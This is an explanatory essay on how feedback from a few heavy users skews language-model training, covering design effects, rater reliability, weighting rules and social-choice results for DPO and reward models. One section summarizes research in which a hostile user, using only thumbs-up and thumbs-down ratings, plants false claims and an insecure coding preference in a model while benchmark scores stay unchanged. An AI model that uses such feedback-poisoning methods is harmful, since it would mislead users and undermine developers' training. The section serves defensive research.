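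In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat. A language model classified 34% of them as involving requests for fiction. Just 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. Some asked for nearly the same story for months, and one returned more than 30 times to a story about a time-traveling news editor. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%.

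These figures imply that the effective number of contributors was at most about 3% of the number of fiction users. Such concentration can change what a model learns to do. A developer who used every conversation would train the model on fiction almost five times as much as one who used a single conversation from each person, even if neither had an opinion about fiction.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, following about 12,000 Copilot users for six months. On both services, many people were active on only a few days, while a small number were active on a great many. But WildChat had far more heavy users than a mainstream product would, probably because people reached it through a website for machine-learning enthusiasts. Its exact percentages may therefore not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

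On Copilot, heavy users brought more complex and more professional tasks than light users. They did so from their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little over time. Practice therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, and a developer can't assume that heavy users' feedback predicts what everyone else will want later. Giving their feedback more weight shifts the model toward their kind of work.

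All these measurements depend on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. WildChat records only a scrambled version of each user's IP address. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks because they were linked to several countries, states or languages, or had more than 161 conversations. These were less than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Some were probably universities or offices with many users, and others may have been one very busy person or an automated program. The estimate of how much a few people dominate the data depends heavily on how many of the removed addresses were of each kind.

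One person may connect from home, a café and a library, so Gupta and colleagues merged IP addresses in the same state that had sent very similar requests. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. A developer with account logins can count users more accurately, although fake accounts make even those counts unreliable.

Sampling users is also risky. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) covers 531,044 conversations from one day in October 2022 on Chai, a chatbot platform. Half had ten messages or fewer, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Those 500 or so conversations probably contained more messages than the shorter half combined. The longest conversations distorted the average so much that the researchers calculated it only from those with up to 100 messages.

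When measuring concentration, it is safer for a developer to count every rater than to take a sample, because a sample can miss the heaviest raters, whose influence the measurement is meant to detect. In the running example, a random tenth of the raters would miss the heavy rater nine times out of ten. The effective number of raters would then be 100 for the 100 people sampled, so influence would look perfectly even.

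Paid annotation seems to be spread more evenly across annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset for which 3,603 annotators in five countries completed a median of 26 conversations each. The busiest completed 249, less than ten times the median and at most about 0.5% of the total. Volunteer annotation can be much less even. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 volunteers, mostly recruited through Facebook groups, labeled comments on Icelandic blogs. They made 113.7 annotations each on average, but the median was only 27.5, so the busier half must have made at least 88% of the annotations. People who press a chatbot's feedback buttons are volunteers too, so their ratings are probably distributed more like the Icelandic annotations than the paid ones.

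### How one person's ratings changed a model

The direct way to measure a person's influence is to train a model with and without their feedback and compare the results. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues at MIT and IBM did this in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) for a hostile user who gives ratings in order to plant a falsehood. Their user could only send messages and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as any customer can. The attackers studied in earlier work, including the benchmark *PoisonBench* (2024), could also write the answers that the model was trained on.

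The team trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, using KTO, which trains on single answers marked good or bad. The first training set had 2,000 examples, and 10% were hostile, with ratings that supported the false claim that a "wag" is an animal living in the jungle. The team then used multiple-choice questions to test how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than a normal one. This happened about 5% of the time before training. After training, it happened 51% of the time with one version of the attack and 65% with another. The rate reached 97% when the team dropped the restriction and wrote the hostile examples directly.

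The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

The team then tested false but plausible financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 stock index, and varied the amounts of hostile and ordinary feedback. In each setting, they trained the model 60 times for each of four false headlines. The table shows how often the model preferred the false headline to a true statement.

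| Hostile ratings | Ordinary ratings | Hostile share | Preferred the false headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 26.75% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 73% |

With five times as much ordinary feedback, the hostile user's share of the feedback fell from 33% to 9%, but the effect fell only from a rise of 58 percentage points to a rise of 41. In another test, 2,000 hostile ratings out of 5,000 led the model to prefer an insecure way of writing a piece of code 53% of the time, up from 3% or less.

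Ordinary ratings diluted the effect so little mainly because they were about other things. A thumbs-up for a recipe does nothing to counter a planted headline about the stock market. In the last row of the table, the hostile user supplied 9% of all ratings but probably all of those about the planted headline, which would make the effective number of contributors on that subject 1. A developer should therefore calculate concentration for each subject as well as for the whole dataset, because the overall figure can be low even when one person supplies most of the ratings on a subject.

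The training method also helps explain the result. The team went through the data once, in batches of 33 ratings, and adjusted the model's weights after each batch. With 3,000 ratings there were about 90 batches, each containing 11 hostile ratings on average. With 11,000 there were about 330 batches, each containing 3. Adding ordinary ratings reduced each hostile rating's share of the overall loss, so each adjustment pushed the model less toward the false headline. But it also increased the number of adjustments, so the total push stayed roughly the same. If this holds more widely, capping the number of ratings counted per person would protect a model better than capping each person's percentage of the ratings, because a percentage cap would allow more hostile ratings as the dataset grew.

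An honest heavy rater would seldom have such an effect, because few people give 1,000 ratings in support of one claim. The heavy rater's 2,000 ratings would normally cover many subjects, most of which other people also rate. The exception is a subject nobody else rates, like Latin verse in the earlier example.

It is less clear how well hostile ratings would work against a commercial model. The ordinary ratings in the experiment came from UltraFeedback, a dataset already used to train Zephyr, so the model had little left to learn from them. In a real product, other users would also ask about the stock market, and some would reward true answers or complain about false ones, though almost no one would do so for an invented animal. Hilel and colleagues did not test how many ratings favoring the truth it would take to cancel the hostile ones.

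Zephyr is also a small model with unreliable knowledge, and it preferred the false headlines about a third of the time even without hostile training. A larger model might resist a planted claim because it has more knowledge, or it might learn the claim from fewer examples. An experiment on one model can't show which. The datasets were also small. The largest had 11,000 ratings, close to the 12,000 in the running example, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more. Hilel and colleagues add that companies may already filter out hostile ratings before training.

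The team presented a later version of the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. *LLM Hypnosis* reports in its abstract that the effects also appear with DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, so they do not depend on KTO. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues conclude in their poster that the effect depends on the absolute number of hostile ratings and that ordinary ratings do not reduce it.

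The effect was much smaller in the poster's tests where the model had to answer in its own words. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim about the wag 65% of the time, but it made that claim in only 11% of its free answers, even with a large volume of training data. For the financial news, the figures were 86.7% and 8%. In most cases, training had made the falsehood more probable than the alternative offered without making the model state it. The multiple-choice results therefore overstate how often users would see the false claim, though a false answer to roughly one question in ten would still be a serious fault in a product used by millions of people.

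## How much each further rating from the same person tells you

To choose a weighting rule, a developer needs to know how much each new rating from a person adds to their earlier ones. Suppose the developer wants to learn whether users in general prefer long or short answers. The first time someone chooses a long answer, that choice is some evidence. By the two-thousandth time, the developer knows this person's taste almost perfectly but has learned hardly anything more about anyone else's. A simple statistical model quantifies this.

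### Why the value of repetition levels off

The model treats each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = μ + u + v

Here μ is the average opinion of all users. The personal leaning u is how far one person's taste departs from that average, and it stays the same in every rating they give. The noise v changes from one rating to the next, and covers things like a hurried click or a bad mood. Let τ² be the variance of the leanings, meaning their average squared size, and σ² the variance of the noise. The within-person correlation is the leanings' share of the total:

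ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If ρ is 0, nobody has a personal leaning, so one person's ratings are no more alike than ratings from different people. If ρ is 1, each person gives the same rating every time.

Now suppose a developer averages m ratings from one person to estimate μ. The noise partly cancels, so its variance falls to σ²/m. The leaning is the same in all m ratings, so its variance stays at τ² however many there are. Averaging one rating each from q different people shrinks both, to (τ² + σ²)/q. Setting the two results equal and solving for q gives the number of independent ratings that one person's m ratings are worth:

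q = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.2, the ceiling is 5:

| Ratings from one person | Independent ratings they are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 2,000 | 5.0 |

Even a weak correlation matters at high volume. With ρ = 0.01, the heavy rater's 2,000 ratings are worth only 95.

Statisticians call the denominator of this formula the design effect. Medical researchers use it to plan trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits Cornfield with identifying the problem.

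In the running example, with ρ = 0.2, an ordinary person's 10 ratings are worth 3.6 independent ones and the heavy rater's 2,000 are worth 5.0. A common way to combine groups of different sizes is to weight each group by the precision of its average, as *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* describes for trials. That would give the heavy rater 1.4 times the weight of an ordinary person, compared with 200 times under the proportional rule.

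Counting every rating in full does more harm than wasting the extra ones. *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes* gives the design effect for that case, which replaces m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Here that is 342, so the design effect is about 69, and all 12,000 ratings together are worth 174 independent ones. Without the heavy rater, the other 10,000 would be worth 3,571. The developer would therefore learn about 20 times as much about the average user by throwing the heavy rater's feedback away as by counting all of it equally. (The effective number of 35 contributors calculated earlier is the same sum with ρ = 1.)

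The value of ρ depends on the subject, and a developer can estimate it from logs by comparing how often two choices match when they come from the same person and when they come from different people. In the earlier example, 80% of the ratings come from people who choose the long answer nine times in ten, and the rest come from people who choose it one time in ten. Two choices by the same person match 82% of the time, and two by different people match 61.5% of the time. Dividing the extra agreement by the maximum possible, (82 − 61.5)/(100 − 61.5), gives a ρ of 0.53. On that question, no number of ratings from one person could be worth more than 1.9 independent ones.

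### The opposite answer for personal settings

When the developer is setting up one person's own assistant, that person's leaning is what they want to know, and only the noise is in the way. The best estimate under the same model mixes the person's own average with everyone's:

personal estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × everyone's average

w = m / (m + k), where k = (1 − ρ)/ρ

With ρ = 0.2, k is 4, so after four ratings the person's own average and everyone's average count equally. The weight on the person's own ratings is 20% after one rating, 56% after five, 83% after 20 and 96% after 100, and it keeps rising toward 100%. Suppose users in general choose the long answer 45% of the time, and a new user has chosen it five times out of five. The formula predicts that this user will choose it about 76% of the time, compared with the 100% that the five ratings alone would suggest.

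A heavy rater's feedback should therefore almost completely determine their own settings, but count for no more in the shared model than single ratings from five people. Both curves flatten at the same rate because w is ρ times the number of independent ratings in the table. After 100 ratings, further ratings barely improve either estimate. This calculation assumes that tastes stay fixed. If someone's taste changes, their recent ratings should count for more than their old ones.

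### Judging the same thing again and judging something new

One person's repeated judgments of the same thing add very little. In three annual promotions, the Dutch chain Holland Casino offered €100,000 for the best guess at how many small objects filled a large champagne glass, and many visitors guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, applied the model above to nearly 1.2 million of these guesses. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy. But after removing the effect of practice, they estimated that an unlimited number of guesses from one person was worth only about 1.5 guesses from different people, which implies a ρ of about two thirds.

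Waiting between guesses made the later ones somewhat more informative. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once and about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. With the wait, one person's repeated guesses could be worth at most those of nearly two people. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Repeating the judgment improved accuracy and asking different people improved it more, but waiting several days between attempts made no significant difference. On balance, 50 ratings of similar answers in one evening should probably count for less than 50 spread over a year.

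The casino data also show a limit to asking more people. In 2015 the typical guess, measured by the geometric mean, was 86% too high. More guessers would have made the estimate of μ more precise, but μ itself was wrong. When feedback is evidence about a fact, independent ratings are valuable only if people's errors don't all point the same way.

Most of a heavy rater's feedback concerns answers they have not rated before, and each of those ratings can add something new. If someone compares answers to 2,000 different questions, the reward model can learn, for example, which of two explanations of a Latin poem is clearer and which pasta recipe works. It also learns 2,000 times over that this person likes long answers. The formula limits the value of the repeated lesson about length, but not of the separate lessons about poems and recipes. A cap on ratings per person limits both, because a single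 click doesn't show whether the person preferred an answer for its length or its content.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how strongly a personal taste can carry over to new cases. Three Bangla speakers scored eight language models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences. One rater's scores rose by a third of a point for every extra emoji, while another's hardly changed. Dropping one rater changed the winning model in two of the three possible cases. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need about 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. An estimate from three people is rough, but it rests on the same reason as the formula, which is that more sentences don't cancel out a rater's liking for emojis.

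In that study, differences between raters accounted for 29% of the variation that was not due to the models' average quality. Part of this was because some raters scored more generously than others, with the three raters' average scores ranging from 2.9 to 4.4 out of 5. Generosity matters less when people choose between two answers, because it raises both equally. Choices may therefore have a lower ρ than scores or thumbs-ups on the same subject.

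Treating one person's ratings as independent can make a test look more reliable than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated tests using a dataset in which 17,280 people had judged the toxicity of social-media comments in batches of 20. Each test compared a model that matched the human raters with one that had 30% of its responses randomly altered. When the simulation didn't account for who had given each rating, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell the models apart on seven of eight measures, but keeping batches and their raters together raised that number to 1,000 on some measures and 2,500 on others.

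In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), adding a third human rater barely improved the reliability of essay scores, while adding writing tasks did improve it. Essay raters usually follow a shared scoring guide, which leaves less room for personal leanings. The same is probably true of contractors whom a developer trains to apply its rules, so many ratings from one contractor need less discounting than many from one user.

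### When heavy raters differ from everyone else

The formula assumes that people who rate a lot are otherwise like people who rate a little. But frequent raters may know more, pay less attention or hold unusual opinions, and each difference affects the calculation differently.

Expertise raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If a heavy rater knew the subject well enough that their leaning had a quarter of the usual variance, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 20. However, repeated judgments by experts can add even less than those by novices. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. Averaging one untrained person's responses improved accuracy. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate, but averaging a person's own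 responses no longer helped because they varied so little. Averaging across different people still helped. An expert's judgment therefore deserves more weight on each new case, but repeating it should add hardly any.

Random clicks weaken any real preference in the data because they pull the result toward an even split. If 1,000 ordinary raters pick the better answer 90% of the time and the heavy rater clicks at random, the better answer's share falls to 83%.

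Unusual opinions are the most serious problem, because they can shift the average in one direction. Facebook's most frequent commenters, for example, tended to be older and more conservative than its other users. Saturation limits how far one such person can move the average, but a large group of them can still move it if each rater up to the ceiling gets more weight than someone who rates once. (The same formula can also treat a group as a single source.)

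Heavy users account for more of a model's use, so a change they dislike spoils more conversations. That is one reason to give their ratings extra weight, regardless of how much those ratings reveal. Medical researchers face a similar choice when clinics differ in size. *CRT-Estimands Framework* separates a treatment's effect on the average patient, which gives each patient equal weight, from its effect on the average clinic, which gives each clinic equal weight. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains that researchers can estimate the effect on the average clinic by weighting each patient by one over the number of patients in their clinic. The equal-per-person rule does the same with ratings, weighting each one by one over the number of ratings that person gave.

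If the heavy rater also had a sixth of all conversations, long answers would suit 54% of conversations even though most people lean toward short ones. A developer might reasonably care about that, but it is an argument for weighting people by how much they use the model, and someone who rates every answer may use it no more than someone who never rates any. Personal settings also weaken the argument, because they can give the heavy rater long answers without changing the default.

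### Estimating how reliable a rater is

A developer can check paid annotators by including questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice. Both are hard to do with users, who choose their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way around this: when the product asks a user to choose between two answers, it takes one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A user who reads both will usually pick the stronger model's answer, and one who clicks at random will pick it half the time. In general,

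P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (p − ½)

where p is how often fully attentive users pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1.

For one pair of models in their experiments, p was 0.74. A user with η = 0.98 would then pick the stronger model 74% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 would pick it 55% of the time. That is about 37 times against 27 over 50 choices, but only about 7 against 5 over 10 choices, a gap that chance could easily produce. A developer could therefore use the heavy rater's 2,000 ratings to estimate almost exactly how attentive that person is, while learning little about other people's tastes. The developer could make only rough guesses about how attentive each of the 1,000 ordinary raters is.

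Cai and Li estimate η using expectation-maximization. The procedure starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, then uses that guess and each user's choices to estimate that user's attentiveness. It uses these estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The choices alone aren't enough to determine both η and p. If someone picks the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive (η = 1) with p = 0.6, or mostly inattentive (η = 0.2) with p = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to find p.

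Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who gave 50 ratings each. When a simulated user was attentive, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. They then trained a language model with DPO, either on all the ratings or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 4, 6, 6 and 1 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, so there was no stronger model to pick, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which a real developer couldn't know, would have raised it to 67%.

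Because the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, these tests don't show whether it can tell carelessness from unusual taste. If the stronger model tends to write shorter answers, the heavy rater, who always picks the long one, would get an η near zero, and the filter would discard 2,000 sincere choices as random clicks. The main analysis assumes that p is the same for every user. When it varies, Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their questions into account, but someone with a rare taste may have no similar users to be grouped with.

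Asking the same question twice is a more direct test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. It also examines repeats in existing data. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

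Their overall figure for PRISM is harder to interpret. Of 683 closely matched pairs of ratings by the same person, 136 differed by at least 15 points. But more than half of those 136 concerned different answers, which may have deserved different scores. Only 44 involved the same prompt, answer and model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a person's inconsistency doesn't cancel out over many ratings the way random noise would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with that person's ratings in general. This measure could count careful people as inconsistent, because someone who distinguishes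 harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones will vary more than someone who calls them all dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether dropping inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

They also found that traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen it out by choosing raters with particular traits. Their PluriHarms analysis did not include how many ratings each person gave, so it doesn't show whether people who give many ratings are more careless than others.

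Raters can be more consistent than this on a well-defined task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

### When the choice of weights makes no difference

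A developer can compare two averages to see whether the weighting rule matters. The per-rating average counts every rating equally, and the per-person average counts every person equally. The gap between them is

per-rating average − per-person average = Cov(n, x) / n̄

where n is the number of ratings a person gives, x is that person's average rating and n̄ is the average number of ratings per person. Cov(n, x), the covariance, is positive if people who rate more also tend to give higher ratings, negative if they tend to give lower ones, and zero if the two are unrelated.

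When the heavy rater always chooses the long answer, long answers get 54% averaged per rating but 45% averaged per person, so which style wins depends on the weighting rule. The two averages would be equal if the heavy rater chose long answers as often as everyone else, or if everyone gave the same number of ratings.

The weight each person's ratings get hardly matters when everyone agrees. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers by language models, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. A developer could give one person's ratings half the total weight and get nearly the same results.

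Within each category, Ghafouri and colleagues' per-person and per-comparison averages differed by less than a point, which is weaker evidence that weights don't matter. Those averages measured the size of the disagreements in the 44 PRISM cases, rather than the ratings themselves. With all the categories combined, the averages differed by 1.8 points (33.2 per person and 35.0 per comparison). The cases are too few to show what happens when one person supplies a sixth of a large dataset.

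A developer should compare the per-rating and per-person averages separately for each subject, because opposite gaps on two subjects can cancel in the total. Even if the two averages match, they may not stay matched if one person supplies much of the data. If the heavy rater switched from choosing long answers 45% of the time to always choosing them, the per-rating average would rise by 9 points, while the per-person average would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

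## Choosing how to weight people against each other

When the per-rating and per-person averages favor different answers, the developer has to decide how much say each person gets, because more data won't show which average to follow. Economists and political scientists study the same problem in elections, in a field called social choice theory, and researchers have recently begun to apply its results to training on feedback.

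In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that if people's choices are to determine how answers rank, the developer must add up people's scores, possibly with a different weight for each person. Choices reveal only the gaps between a person's scores, and a weighted sum can rank answers using those gaps alone. Other methods, such as trying to raise the lowest score anyone gives, would require information that choices can't reveal. The developer still has to choose the weights. Shirali and colleagues favor equal weights and think unequal ones need a strong justification.

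### Five rules on the same ratings

The table applies five rules to the running example. The fourth column gives the number of heavy raters needed for long answers to win, assuming that the 1,000 ordinary raters choose short answers 55% of the time and heavy raters always choose long ones.

| Rule | Heavy rater's share | Weight compared with an ordinary rater | Heavy raters needed to change the default | Main argument |
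|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16.7% | 200 times | 1 | Heavy users receive more of the answers |
| Square-root | 1.4% | 14 times | 8 | People who care more rate more |
| Cap of 50 ratings | 0.5% | 5 times | 21 | No one person can do much damage |
| Statistical, ρ = 0.2 | 0.14% | 1.4 times | 72 | It estimates average opinion most accurately |
| Equal per person | 0.1% | 1 time | 101 | Everyone deserves the same say |

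Every rule except the proportional one stops a single heavy rater from changing this default. The other four differ mainly in how large a group is needed to change it. It takes eight people under the square-root rule and 101 under equal weighting.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the questions people rate are a fair sample of the questions people ask, ordinary pooled training leaves each person as well off, on average, as a lottery would. For each request, the lottery picks a rater at random, with chances equal to their shares of the ratings on that request, and gives the answer that rater would choose. This makes the case for the proportional rule easier to judge. In the running example, the heavy rater would decide one request in six, which is defensible only if that person also makes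 about one request in six.

A cap is easy to defend when the developer doesn't know why someone rates so much. The heavy rater may be an enthusiast or a faulty script, but either way counts for no more than five ordinary people. Its weakness is that the number is arbitrary. In this example, a cap of 10 would give the same result as equal weighting, and a cap of 2,000 the same result as the proportional rule.

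The statistical weight is the number of independent ratings that a person's feedback is worth. It matches the proportional rule when ρ = 0 and equal weighting when ρ = 1. A developer who only wants an accurate estimate of average opinion can therefore measure ρ instead of choosing between those two rules on principle. The heavy rater gets about ten times an ordinary person's weight if ρ is 0.01, but only 1.09 times if ρ is 0.53, as in the earlier example about answer length.

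Equal weighting rests on the idea that people are entitled to the same say, however many ratings they give. It loses some accuracy because one person's single rating counts as much as another person's 20. Suppose half of the raters give one rating each, the other half give 20, and ρ = 0.2. Equal weighting then needs about 60% more people than statistical weighting to estimate the average opinion equally well. A product with millions of users can easily find the extra people for common subjects, but it may not have enough for rare ones.

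### Quadratic voting and free clicks

The square-root rule has the most elaborate theory behind it. People who care more about an outcome may be willing to put in more effort, so a voting system could use effort to measure how much they care. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyzes a system in which a group chooses between two options by buying votes. Someone who buys v votes pays v² dollars, and the side with more votes wins.

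For someone who has bought v votes, the next one costs about 2v dollars, so each vote costs more than the last. Its benefit to the buyer is how much they care, u, multiplied by the chance that one more vote changes the result. People keep buying until the cost of the next vote equals its benefit. If the chance is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to u, so the option that people value more in total wins. Someone who cares ten times as much as a neighbor buys ten times as many votes and pays a hundred times as much. Only squared pricing makes votes proportional to u. At a flat price per vote, the cost of the next vote would never rise to match its benefit, and the people who cared most would buy far more than their share.

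The square-root rule works the same way if votes are based on the number of ratings a person gives. The heavy rater gives 2,000 ratings and gets about 45 votes, and an ordinary rater gives 10 and gets about 3.

But giving a rating takes almost no effort, and people differ in how much they mind it. If c is how much someone minds the time and boredom of each click, the same calculation gives them votes in proportion to u/c. A person who minds clicking a quarter as much as someone else gets four times the votes for the same strength of feeling, and a person who enjoys it, or has written a script to do it, has no reason to stop. The square root of someone's number of ratings therefore measures their spare time as much as their concern. It may not even measure concern about the right thing, because someone who rates every answer out of habit isn't doing so because they care about length.

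A developer could give every user the same monthly budget of credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one question or one vote on each of a hundred questions. Using more credits on one question would then mean giving up influence on others, which is the kind of sacrifice the theory needs. But users would also have to decide what they want to change about the model, and most don't even press the thumbs-up button.

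Even when votes cost real money, the argument has a gap, because people don't all have the same chance of changing the result. If most people favor one side and a small shift in votes can decide the outcome, someone with an extreme opposing view may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overrule everyone else. Lalley and Weyl close this gap by proving that such a buyer appears in a group of N people with a probability of roughly 1/N, so the expected loss shrinks toward zero as the group grows. Their proof relies on the price of votes being high enough to make such purchases rare, so it doesn't carry over to feedback given through free clicks.

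### What pooled training does when people disagree

A weighting rule sets how many votes each person has. The training method determines how those votes combine, in a way few developers chose deliberately. Shirali and colleagues show that with enough data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival placed below them. For a language model, an answer's Borda count is how often it would beat another answer drawn at random from the training data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives a closely related result for reward models, whose scores reproduce each answer's average win rate apart from a small correction.

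When people agree, the Borda count puts the best answer first. When they disagree, it can favor an answer that hardly anyone cares for. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equal groups who score summaries by length:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

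Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but they beat both long and short ones 50.3% of the time, because two of the three groups prefer medium in each comparison. DPO therefore learns to write medium summaries.

The weighting rule can decide the winner in a contest this close. If 1,000 ordinary raters divide evenly among the groups and the heavy rater belongs to the group that likes long summaries, long summaries win under the proportional and square-root rules. Medium ones win under the other three, so one person with 14 times the ordinary weight is enough to change the result.

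The Borda count also depends on which answers people compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They then calculated how the ranking of the options would change if raters saw some options more often than others, while people's opinions and weights stayed the same. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. In half of the cases, changing less than a quarter of the sampling was enough.

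This gives a heavy user a second way to influence the model. Someone who repeatedly asks for the same kind of answer fills the data with near-copies, and if other people later rate those answers, each copy counts as another rival in the Borda count. A limit on that user's ratings doesn't prevent this, but a limit on prompts, like the 200 per user ID in OpenAI's early work, does reduce it. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward-model training is not robust to near-copies and propose a version that gives an answer less weight the more it resembles others. In a small test with language models as raters, adding copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the corrected ones. The correction reduces the weight of repeated answers but not of people who give many ratings, so a developer would need both the correction and a limit per person.

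### Why strong preferences count for less

A single choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this puts people with firm preferences at a disadvantage. It proves that, under some assumptions about how answers differ, pooled training learns a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks one answer over the other. The weight is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time, 0.09 for someone who picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time.

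Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 point and 30% prefer answer B by 10 points. On average, B is ahead by 2.3 points. But the larger group picks A 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A gets 51% of all choices and training ranks it first.

Without the smaller group, A would have won 73% of the choices instead of 51%, so Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that training ignores the people who care most. As a person's preference grows stronger, its weight shrinks roughly in proportion, so the person's influence levels off but doesn't disappear. Elections work similarly, since passionate and lukewarm voters each cast one ballot. A developer who believes in political equality may accept this, but one who wants to do the most total good has reason to object.

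One argument for letting volume count a little is that if a single click can't express a strong preference, people can express it only by clicking more. But clicking takes little effort, so extra clicks are weak evidence of strong feeling. A developer would learn more about how much people care from a scale that runs from "slightly better" to "much better".

The Sign Estimator, which gives the paper its name, changes the training loss to predict only which answer people pick more often, whereas standard training fits how often they pick each one. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, strong preferences on one side balance those on the other, so the more popular answer also has the higher average score. In tests with simulated people modeled on real ones, whose tastes did not have to be symmetric, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from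 12% to 8% and the error in the direction of those preferences from 63 to 41 degrees.

However, the Sign Estimator doesn't help in the example above, where the tastes are lopsided. A gets 51% of the choices, so this method also ranks A first. It also doesn't replace a weighting rule, because it follows the majority of ratings, and under the proportional rule one person can supply that majority.

### What knowing who rated makes possible

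The difficulty in that example comes from treating ratings as anonymous. If 60% of all choices favor the long answer, everyone might be picking it six times out of ten, or 60% of people might always pick it and the rest never. Anonymous data look identical in the two cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can reliably rank answers by people's average score from anonymous choices, however many choices it has. Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result with only two people and two answers, where the error can be arbitrarily large.

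A little information about who made each choice helps a great deal. If a developer can link two choices by the same person, they can tell the two cases apart by the within-person correlation, because repeated choices match 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs to estimate how much people differ on each question and add a correction to DPO. In a small simulation, the correction moved the model toward the answers with the highest average score.

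Shirali and colleagues also tried a method that needs a judgment from every type of person on every comparison and trains only on the comparisons where all types agree. With three simulated types who differed over length, reward models trained this way agreed with the true average preference 93.9% of the time, up from 89.6%. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They prove that with more than three types, any DPO-like method that is sure to reach the right answer must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. To avoid discarding this data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data.

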